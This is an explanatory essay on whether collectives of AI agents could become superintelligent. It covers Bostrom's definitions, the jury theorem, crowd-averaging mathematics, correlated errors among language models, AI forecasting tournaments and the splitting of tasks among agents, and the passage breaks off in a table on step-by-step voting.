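# Collective intelligence and simulated societies as a path to superintelligence

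## What collective superintelligence means and where the idea comes from

Collective superintelligence is the idea that many minds could together form a superintelligent system, even if none of them is superintelligent alone. The members could be people, computer programs or both. Recent interest centres on programs because they now do a good deal of work that used to require a person, and because anyone who has one copy of a program can make many more.

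Most of these programs run on a language model, which is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune the parameters on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, after which the parameters usually stay fixed. Developers then get more out of the finished model through longer chains of reasoning, retrieval of outside documents and software tools, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. An agent is a language model with tools and memory that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A collective is a set of agents or people whose outputs depend on one another or are combined into one result.

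The claim that such a collective could be superintelligent even though none of its members is may seem trivially true or wildly ambitious, depending on what "superintelligent" means. Writers on the subject have used the word in several senses.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and later writers tend to start from his distinctions. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at ordinary ones. Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of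 smaller intellects. Bostrom counts such a system as superintelligent if its performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

Collectives do best on work that splits into parts which the members can do at the same time. A searcher who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary searchers would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. *Superintelligence 5* concludes from such differences that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything, and that it needs less communication.

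The guide considers one counterexample, the variety of knowledge and approach within a group, but dismisses it because a single fast system could also vary its approach over time. That dismissal seems too quick. Someone who checks her own proof ten times may well miss the same gap each time, while a colleague would spot it at once. If collectives have an advantage over a single fast mind, it probably comes from the differences among their members.

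Bostrom also distinguished what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He thought the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but are equal in indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually develop the other two. So a collective that lacked deep insight might still eventually build a system that had it, if the collective was good enough at AI research.

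The book treats collectives as a route to superintelligence as well as a form of it. Bostrom's second chapter covers AI, whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and a path he calls "networks and organizations". *SRG 4*, the same reading group's guide to that chapter, describes this last path as people in a connected system becoming more capable through better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and mechanisms that aggregate information. Bostrom named the internet as a whole as a contender. The process is old, and *SRG 4* lists writing, printing, currency, population growth and better governance among the changes that have made human organisations smarter.

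This path doesn't require a thinking machine, and the improvement is gradual. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* diagrams his paths with arrows from networks and organisations to AI and brain emulation, indicating that better organisation can help develop those technologies. The current version of the idea still relies on organisation, but its members are AI systems instead of people.

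### Where to set the bar

In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He argued that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition allowed an ensemble of networked computers, though, and a collective of AI agents might escape both objections, since one agent could speak for the rest and the others could confer before a human listener noticed a pause.

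If superintelligence doesn't require breadth, organisations count as superintelligent. A car company, for example, does things that no person can do alone. By that measure, superintelligence is thousands of years old. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds roughly this view of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

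The threshold in the 2014 book instead compares a candidate with the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, including humanity as a whole. Present humanity cannot meet this threshold because it is one of the systems used for comparison. Bostrom did allow that today's humanity might look close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They take a collective's performance to be the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size.

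The human side of any such comparison can shift, because people grow more capable as their tools improve. In principle, they could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore hold the human side constant. Under their definition, an ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. It should also finish at least ten times faster. They decided against an alternative definition, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance, partly because that would be even harder to meet.

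Humanity today counts as superintelligent in Weyl's sense of the word but falls short of the 2010 bar in the DeepMind definition. It has far more than tens of thousands of experts, and its tools have improved since 2010, so it might beat the reference group on a problem that can easily be divided among many people. But it is unlikely to do so on virtually every problem, and few fields could complete a ten-year programme in one year by adding people.

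Even careful writers shift between the low and high bars for superintelligence. When Genewein and colleagues discuss groups, they write of human intelligence aggregating into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", where "superintelligent" can only mean better than one person. The difference matters for evidence because an experiment in which five agents beat one agent supports the low-bar claim but doesn't show how five agents compare with an entire research field.

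### Group agents

Bostrom's complaint that a company is not an intellect raises the question of whether a group can hold beliefs and pursue goals of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can. Genewein and colleagues draw on their work when they suggest that AGI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and motives differ from those of their members.

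A group can reach a conclusion that every one of its members rejects. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product, and they agree to launch it if and only if it is safe, legal and profitable. One director doubts only its safety, another only its legality, and the third only its profitability, so all three oppose the launch. But a majority believes that each condition is met. If the board votes on each condition and applies its rule, it will launch a product that every director thinks it should not launch. If it votes directly on the launch, it will reject the product even though majorities believe it is safe, legal and profitable, which breaks the board's own rule. To stay consistent, the board needs a procedure that works from the group's judgements and sometimes overrides those of its members. A group that follows such a procedure over time begins to look like an agent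 in its own right.

Being an agent and being intelligent are separate properties of a group. The average of a thousand guesses can be more accurate than almost every individual guess, but nobody would say the average has goals. A divided cabinet still has policies, though it may be less intelligent than its smartest minister. The DeepMind definition of ASI concerns performance, so a collective could meet it without being a group agent.

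### Four kinds of collective

Collectives differ greatly in how their members use each other's outputs. The simplest arrangement is pooled answers. Many agents, or many runs of the same agent, work on one question separately, without needing to know that the others exist, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the results.

In an orchestrated team, an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Genewein and colleagues expect this division of labour to overcome limits of a single system, such as how much text a model can take in at once. They also expect AI teams to work under much more central control than human firms do. People exchange information slowly, so a large firm needs layers of managers who condense it on the way up. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee in a fairly literal sense.

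In a market, agents trade services, and prices and auctions allocate the work without an orchestrator. This arrangement has roots in Eric Drexler's view of AI as a network of services.

A simulated society may not have a task. Many agents interact over a long time in a shared simulated environment, and any product is whatever they learn and build up. The most extreme version that Genewein and colleagues describe comes from a 2012 paper by Marcus Hutter, one of those colleagues. In it, digital intelligences inhabit a virtual world and keep improving it, and their only tie to the physical world is their desire for more computing power.

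Working systems mix these arrangements. An orchestrator, for example, can take a vote among its subordinates. It is still useful to distinguish them because they fail for different reasons. A vote gives the wrong answer when the voters share a mistake, while a team with excellent members can fail if the task can't be divided into parts.

### From Minsky to the DeepMind report

The idea that intelligence might arise from parts that have little of it predates language models. In the mid-1980s, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* that a single human mind consists of many simple processes, each mindless by itself.

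Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied a similar idea to networks of people and machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Most of his remarks on networks were more practical. He wanted local networks to produce human teams more effective than their members, and he proposed treating such a team as a "combination organism" whose rules of order would let each member's expertise count without the member's ego getting in the way. Of all his proposals, he thought the use of the internet as a joint human and machine tool was advancing fastest.

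Vinge also raised a doubt that remains unresolved. He called thinking that is only faster "weak superhumanity", and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would ever add up to a human insight. The same doubt applies to increasing the number of minds instead of their speed.

Bostrom's book came two decades later, and in 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo applied its vocabulary to machine learning. In *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020), he thought it reasonably likely that developers would train AGI in a setting with many agents. In that case, he argued, each agent's intelligence is only part of what matters. Cooperating agents will exceed the capabilities of any one of them, and it may then be useful to treat the whole collective as one AGI. Viewed at a large enough scale, humans are arguably like this too. (Ngo notes there that he first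 wrote "population AGI" and changed it to match Bostrom's usage.) A few months later, in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), he included the duplication and cooperation of many AGIs, cultural learning among AIs, and recursive improvement as ways to get from AGI to superintelligence.

The DeepMind report, first published in June 2026 and since revised, lists the idea as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI. The other three are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithms, and AI that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues consider the group pathway plausible but say that researchers poorly understand emergence in systems of many agents. Only the larger-model pathway has a historical record from which to extrapolate.

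### The argument in premises

Put formally, the case for collective superintelligence among AI agents runs roughly like this:

1. Human groups achieve things that no member could achieve alone.
2. People can copy AI agents, speed them up, and pass experience from one to another without loss.
3. The gains from organisation continue as collectives grow to much larger scale.
4. So a large enough collective of agents at about human level would outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, although no single agent would.

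Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it's easy to read too much into it. Nobody designs an airliner alone, but part of a group's advantage is that it can put in more hours. A thousand engineers working for five years do five thousand years of work, and perhaps one engineer who lived that long could design an airliner too. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of one person's time and attention, and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Separating these two factors requires experiments that compare a group with its best member (beating the average member is much easier) on the same problem, with the same total working time.

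Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, and much of it is already true. A program's owner can copy its code and memory, pause it, and start as many instances as the hardware allows. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that computer components run at about ten million times the speed of neurons and communicate about two million times faster. He added that copies could have well-aligned goals, which few human organisations can count on. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models take in several books within seconds, and that a digital mind can have a far larger working memory than a person and move between computers. People lose information when they put what they have learnt into words, and again when others interpret those words, whereas identical AI instances could share the learning signal directly, as averaged adjustments to their parameters.

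However, "without loss" describes copying better than learning. The parameters of today's models mostly stay fixed after training, so what one agent learns on the job reaches another mainly as text. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make one's own, so even a complete record may fall short. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that the narrow channel between human minds has been useful because it forces people to form deep models and abstractions, which machines with wide channels might never need to develop. Researchers could measure how much learning transfers by letting one agent work at a kind of problem until it improves, giving its record to a fresh copy, and testing how much of the improvement the copy shows.

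The argument depends most on premise 3, which also has the least support. Genewein and colleagues think that capability might rise in proportion to the size of a collective or faster, and they want "multi-agent scaling laws", measured rules for how performance changes with the number of agents and the way they are organised. They also warn that the effort of orchestration might grow so quickly that returns soon diminish. They defend the premise by appealing to intuition, saying that with millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, it seems hard to argue that the step to ASI has not occurred. This example increases both speed and number, so it is weak evidence for the effect of number alone.

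A proper test would hold the total computing budget fixed, raise the number of agents, and measure whether results keep improving, both on tasks that split easily and on tasks that do not. It would also give the same budget to one larger model or to one agent that thinks for longer, because if either did better, the collective would be an inefficient use of computing power. The largest collectives tested would have to be big enough to justify a forecast about millions of agents.

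The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that whatever makes human groups outdo their members is present among AI agents. Copies can work in parallel, but they do not automatically bring diversity. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collective built from a single language model, perhaps with different instructions for each agent, can gain from synergy. They observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, so the gains often come from parallel work. The ease of copying that makes premise 2 true therefore weakens the support that premise 1 can give the conclusion, because a thousand copies of one agent may share its blind spots as well as its skills. A useful test would compare groups of equal size and equal average ability, one built from copies of a single model and the other from models with different training.

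## Pooling independent judgements

A thousand copies of one agent may perform only slightly better than a single copy. The gain can be calculated for the simplest kind of collective, which pools its members' answers. Because the members answer separately, any improvement over their individual answers must come from their mistakes cancelling out.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. In his model, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter chooses the correct answer with the same probability p, and the voters are independent, which means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely, so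 the best group size is one.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of three is right 64.8% of the time. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%). With eleven voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6 and the standard deviation is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer people vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number, so it is right about 98% of the time.

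Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the conclusion that huge groups are infallible an artefact of unjustified premises. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to be both competent and independent, and they see a basic tension between the two. If the premises held, a model that does slightly better than chance on hard yes-or-no questions could be made nearly infallible by running it ten thousand times and taking the majority answer.

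Shared evidence is one source of that tension. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and language models train on much of the same internet text. If a witness lies convincingly, each juror is probably wrong about that case, so the jurors are not competent on it. Averaged over many cases, each juror may still be right 60% of the time, but then their judgements are not independent, because one juror's mistake makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading and that the others were wrong too.

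Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are misleading, and each voter is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Each voter's average accuracy is again 60%. A large group will get almost every easy question right and almost every misleading question wrong, so it scores about 50%, which is worse than a single voter. As a crowd grows, its accuracy on two-way questions tends towards the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be right than wrong.

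Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable, but the example suggests that even this depends on misleading questions being fairly rare. Some theorems in the literature surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* have the rival conclusion that the best group size is finite and possibly small.

### Averaging guesses

Pooling also works on numbers. In 1906, about 800 visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton collected the guesses and found a median of 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198. The mean was even closer, according to *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020).

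The social scientist Scott Page popularised a formula that seems to explain such successes, the diversity prediction theorem. Write θ for the truth, sᵢ for the guess of member i, and c for the average of all the guesses. Then:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. For example, suppose three people guess 90, 100 and 140 for a quantity whose true value is 100. The crowd's guess is their average, 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average about 567. The squared distances from the crowd's guess are 400, 100 and 900, so the variance is about 467. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 100.

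The theorem holds for any set of guesses because it is only algebra. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, it guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. The crowd need not beat its best member, and it doesn't in the example, where one of the three people was exactly right.

Page has also argued that large diversity implies a small crowd error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that one cannot raise the variance and assume that the individual errors stay the same. If the third person in the example guesses 170 instead of 140, the variance rises from about 467 to about 1,267, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 100 to 400.

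For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) uses "diversity" to mean that members' errors are weakly correlated, which is different from their guesses being widely spread. Douven also cautions that striking successes like the ox may get too much attention. In large sets of professional forecasts, a simple average often does only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random.

### What correlated errors do

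Suppose that N members make errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. If the members were independent, it would be σ²/N. So the group does as well as a smaller group of independent members, whose number is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 members and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent judgements is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group becomes.

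| Correlation ρ | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten members provide most of the benefit, and the next 990 together add only as much as about 0.6 of an independent member. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would help far more than adding a million members. The formula also overstates how accurate crowds are, because it leaves out any bias that all the members share. If every member overestimates by 10%, their average will also be 10% too high.

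Pooling therefore keeps improving accuracy at enormous scale only if new members keep making new kinds of error, which copies of the same agent don't do.

### Crowds of forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of pooling because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters give their judgements. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which rival teams estimated the probabilities of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, pooled their forecasts, and put the most accurate volunteers into teams of "superforecasters".

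These superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* takes this comparison from a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues. This large advantage comes from choosing good members, who also talked to each other, so it is better evidence for selecting members well than for having many of them.

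The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, ran an early test of pooling with language models. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus to twelve models, three times each, and used the median answer. The model crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd, drawn from 925 forecasters, scored 0.19 (lower is better), a difference well within chance. This is weak evidence that the two crowds are equally accurate, because a test with so few questions could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, and the model crowd scored just 0.05 better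 than answering 50% every time.

GPT-4, the most capable model, scored 0.15 on its own. The crowd beat nine of its twelve members but did worse than GPT-4. Most of the models also shared a bias towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, although only 45% of the events happened. Taking the median does little to correct a bias that most of the models share.

Douven tried to make better use of the disagreements among models. He asked 15 of them, from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities without letting them search the internet. For the main comparison he used 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold that all resolved after the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models' probabilities scored 0.313 (lower is better), worse than always saying 50%. A formula that gave each model a weight, fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored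 0.241, better than every individual model.

The learnt weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with how accurate it was. Nine models received negative weights, so when one of them raised its probability, the formula lowered the combined forecast. A pool can evidently beat its best member if someone keeps a record of how the members err. But a score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25, and a neural network that Douven trained for the same purpose scored 0.264. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting misplaced confidence.

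Human traders did far better than the models. On a larger set of 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266, while Manifold's price at the latest training cutoff of any model scored 0.132 (lower is better). Douven attributes the gap to traders betting repeatedly and reacting to one another, which makes a market more than a pool of separate judgements.

Tests on questions that have already resolved can overstate the accuracy of a model that saw the outcomes in training. In Douven's data, the large commercial models appeared to beat the small ones by 36%, but their lead shrank to 9% on the 94 questions without this problem. Live tournaments also avoid it, and AI systems have improved quickly in them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could outperform its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027, and the two nearly tied in a tournament that was under way at the time.

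That tournament ran from January to April 2026 with 173 bots, which are language models with added instructions, search tools and other software. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the ten best bots and those of the professionals, then scored the two teams against each other, with zero meaning a tie. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval: −4.87 to 2.37). In a comparison from the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

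The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and pools of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling therefore added roughly two or three points, a difference that could be noise, while the team's score had improved by almost nineteen points since the previous year. Pools of 30 or more bots did clearly worse because each extra bot was weaker than the last.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal Cups for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the Cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes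 to exhibition results. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute, using a more demanding test, found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

These wins are better evidence of the bots' ability than of the benefit of using many forecasters, although many entries are small collectives. The bot that won the spring tournament combines several runs, according to its maker. A bot that came eleventh takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models, and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate little with the rest. But the bots also read the news and do long research, and a tournament ranking cannot separate the effect of pooling from the effect of better information. The bots' success may not extend to every kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly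 worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one event is if another happens.

### Producing an answer and picking it out

Asking a single language model the same question many times can turn it into a crowd. The model normally chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary. This method, called repeated sampling, can help in two very different ways.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 40% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. But only about five of those hundred answers will be correct, and someone still has to identify them.

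Voting won't find correct answers that the model rarely gives, because it selects whatever the model says most often. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and every other answer much less often, that wrong answer will almost certainly win a vote among a hundred attempts, and more attempts will make this even more likely. Voting is useful when a mostly reliable model makes occasional slips, which is why some systems vote on each step of a long task.

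Pooling is much more effective when a mechanical check can identify correct answers. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof line by line. The owner can then discard failed attempts and keep one that passes, so making more attempts improves performance. This form of pooling comes closest to what the argument for collective superintelligence requires. It still depends on the model sometimes producing a correct answer and on the check rejecting wrong ones, and few questions in law, strategy or policy have such a check.

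*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how many correct answers a majority vote can miss without a way to check the answers. It tested 15 models on a multiple-choice exam. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

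The paper concludes that the collective in a sense "knows" the answer but cannot recover it by voting. But the 98.4% figure is poor evidence of knowledge. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Comparing the vote with the best model is a sounder test, and the vote did worse.

### How alike the models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% at random. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the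 questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

The random baseline is not a demanding one. Some wrong answers tempt almost everybody, so a group of students would also agree on their mistakes more often than chance. Part of the overlap may therefore belong to the questions and not to the models. For pooling, the cause hardly matters, because the errors fail to cancel either way. (These percentages are not values of ρ, so they cannot go straight into the formula for effective group size.)

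Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. Pooling the best available models therefore also means choosing the ones that add the least to each other.

When models make similar errors, it is also harder to pick out good answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A model that selects among its own attempts probably has the same weakness.

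Open-ended requests have no right or wrong answers, so responses can only be compared by how similar they are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

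In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. But the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after this comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river.

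Neither study collected human responses to the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably made responses more varied. This is encouraging for anyone who has to build a collective from a single model, but more varied metaphors do not guarantee more independent errors.

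Whether mixing different models helps seems to depend on the rule that combines their answers. An equal vote did worse than the best model on Colombian law, and the median did worse than the best model in the 2024 forecasting test, but Douven's learnt weights beat every member of the pool. None of these tests compared a mixed pool with an equal number of runs of its best model, which an owner with a fixed budget could choose instead.

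People differ more from a language model than any other potential members of the pool. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the median human forecast and let it revise its own, which improved its score from 0.17 to 0.14. A plain average of the machine and human forecasts did better than GPT-4's revision, scoring 0.13. Part of the improvement reflects the quality of the human forecasts.

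## Dividing a task among many agents

When agents vote, each attempts the whole question, so a question too big for one agent is also too big for the group. An orchestrator can get past this limit by dividing the work, as long as it can also check the parts and fit them together.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 10,000 supplier contracts allow price increases. An orchestrator can give a hundred contracts to each of a hundred agents, check a sample of their answers and merge the lists. No agent needs to know what is in the other agents' contracts. If the company instead wants one new contract that will suit all its suppliers, the orchestrator could give each agent one clause to draft. But the clauses may not fit together even if each is good, because the agent writing about late delivery needs to know what another agent is writing about penalties, and both depend on what a third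 agent has decided about prices.

### Which tasks split well

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and responds only to their overall effect over a longer one. A firm's accountants, for example, may talk to each other all day but need little more from the sales department than a monthly total. A task with this structure splits well among agents because each agent can do its part with only a short summary of the others.

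Simon illustrated the advantage of such a structure with two watchmakers whom customers keep interrupting. One assembles each watch in a single sitting, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds small, stable subassemblies and then joins them. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part goes in. The first watchmaker completes only about one attempt in 23,000. If the second builds subassemblies of ten parts, he completes 90% of his attempts at each one and loses at most ten parts' worth of work to an interruption.

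However, an agent's mistake is often harder to notice than a watch that has fallen apart, because the faulty work can look finished. Splitting the work therefore contains the damage only if someone checks the parts before joining them.

Division of labour can also help with a task that can't be split among agents. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. Other people's work gave him time to develop the theory, but they didn't each derive a piece of it.

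### How small the pieces can be

A much stronger claim is that even very hard thinking can be divided into small pieces, each done by someone who knows little about the rest. The research organisation Ought named this idea factored cognition. If it is true, a large enough collective of modest agents could solve very hard problems, even if each agent were only good enough to do the small pieces.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a training method that relies on this idea. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Genewein and colleagues mention the method as a possible way to make AI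 more capable while keeping its aims in line with human intentions. But the method depends on the person finding a useful split in every round. If the answers to the easier questions can't be combined into an answer to the hard one, the team does no better than a single assistant, and the next assistant has nothing new to learn.

Ought tested the idea on people. Its head, Andreas Stuhlmüller, acknowledged that the early experiments were small and that the participants knew the research background, so they may have been unusually good at writing questions for one another. In 2020 Ought reported further experiments, also largely inconclusive, in which people evaluated arguments about a text piece by piece. Ought expected better results from larger trees of subquestions and from allowing evidence other than direct quotations.

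*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes another experiment, in which programmers took short turns at a mathematical problem, each continuing where the last had stopped. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. But programmers already know that a primality test is a self-contained piece of code with an obvious input and output, so the experiment doesn't show whether strangers working in short turns could divide a problem that nobody has divided before.

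The Polymath projects are the best-known attempt to do original mathematics through open collaboration. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help prove a theorem in the comments on his blog, under rules that encouraged short contributions and half-formed ideas, and the group succeeded. A later project took up Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and greatly reduced that distance. This problem was nearly decomposable. Some participants improved estimates of how primes are distributed, while others searched by computer for suitable patterns of numbers, and an improvement in one part supplied a better number for the rest of the argument.

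Polymath shows that a loosely organised group can do research, but it's weak evidence for factored cognition. The main contributors were expert mathematicians who read each other's comments and understood much of the whole argument. Polymath didn't test whether people could do this through small contributions while seeing only their own piece. The prime project also benefited greatly from a new method that James Maynard and Terence Tao had found separately, which dividing up the existing proof would not have produced.

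### Why long chains fail

A task that divides cleanly among agents can still fail because it has too many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. This is the same problem the first watchmaker had. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the agent could make no more than about one error per ten million steps.

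The calculation applies to tasks where each step relies on the one before and nobody catches the errors. In most work, people notice mistakes and go back to fix them, and a report with one wrong figure may still be useful.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept such errors from accumulating by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, prompts a language model for one step at a time, each in a fresh request, so the model never has to read a long record of earlier work. It collects answers to each step until one leads every other by k votes, then moves on to the next step.

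Suppose each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. The vote then picks the right answer with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is because each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead can be paired with one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, by swapping right and wrong votes. The first sequence has k more right votes than the second, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the vote ends correctly. With p = 0.99, the odds are 99ᵏ to 1.

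| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing wrongly at a step | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
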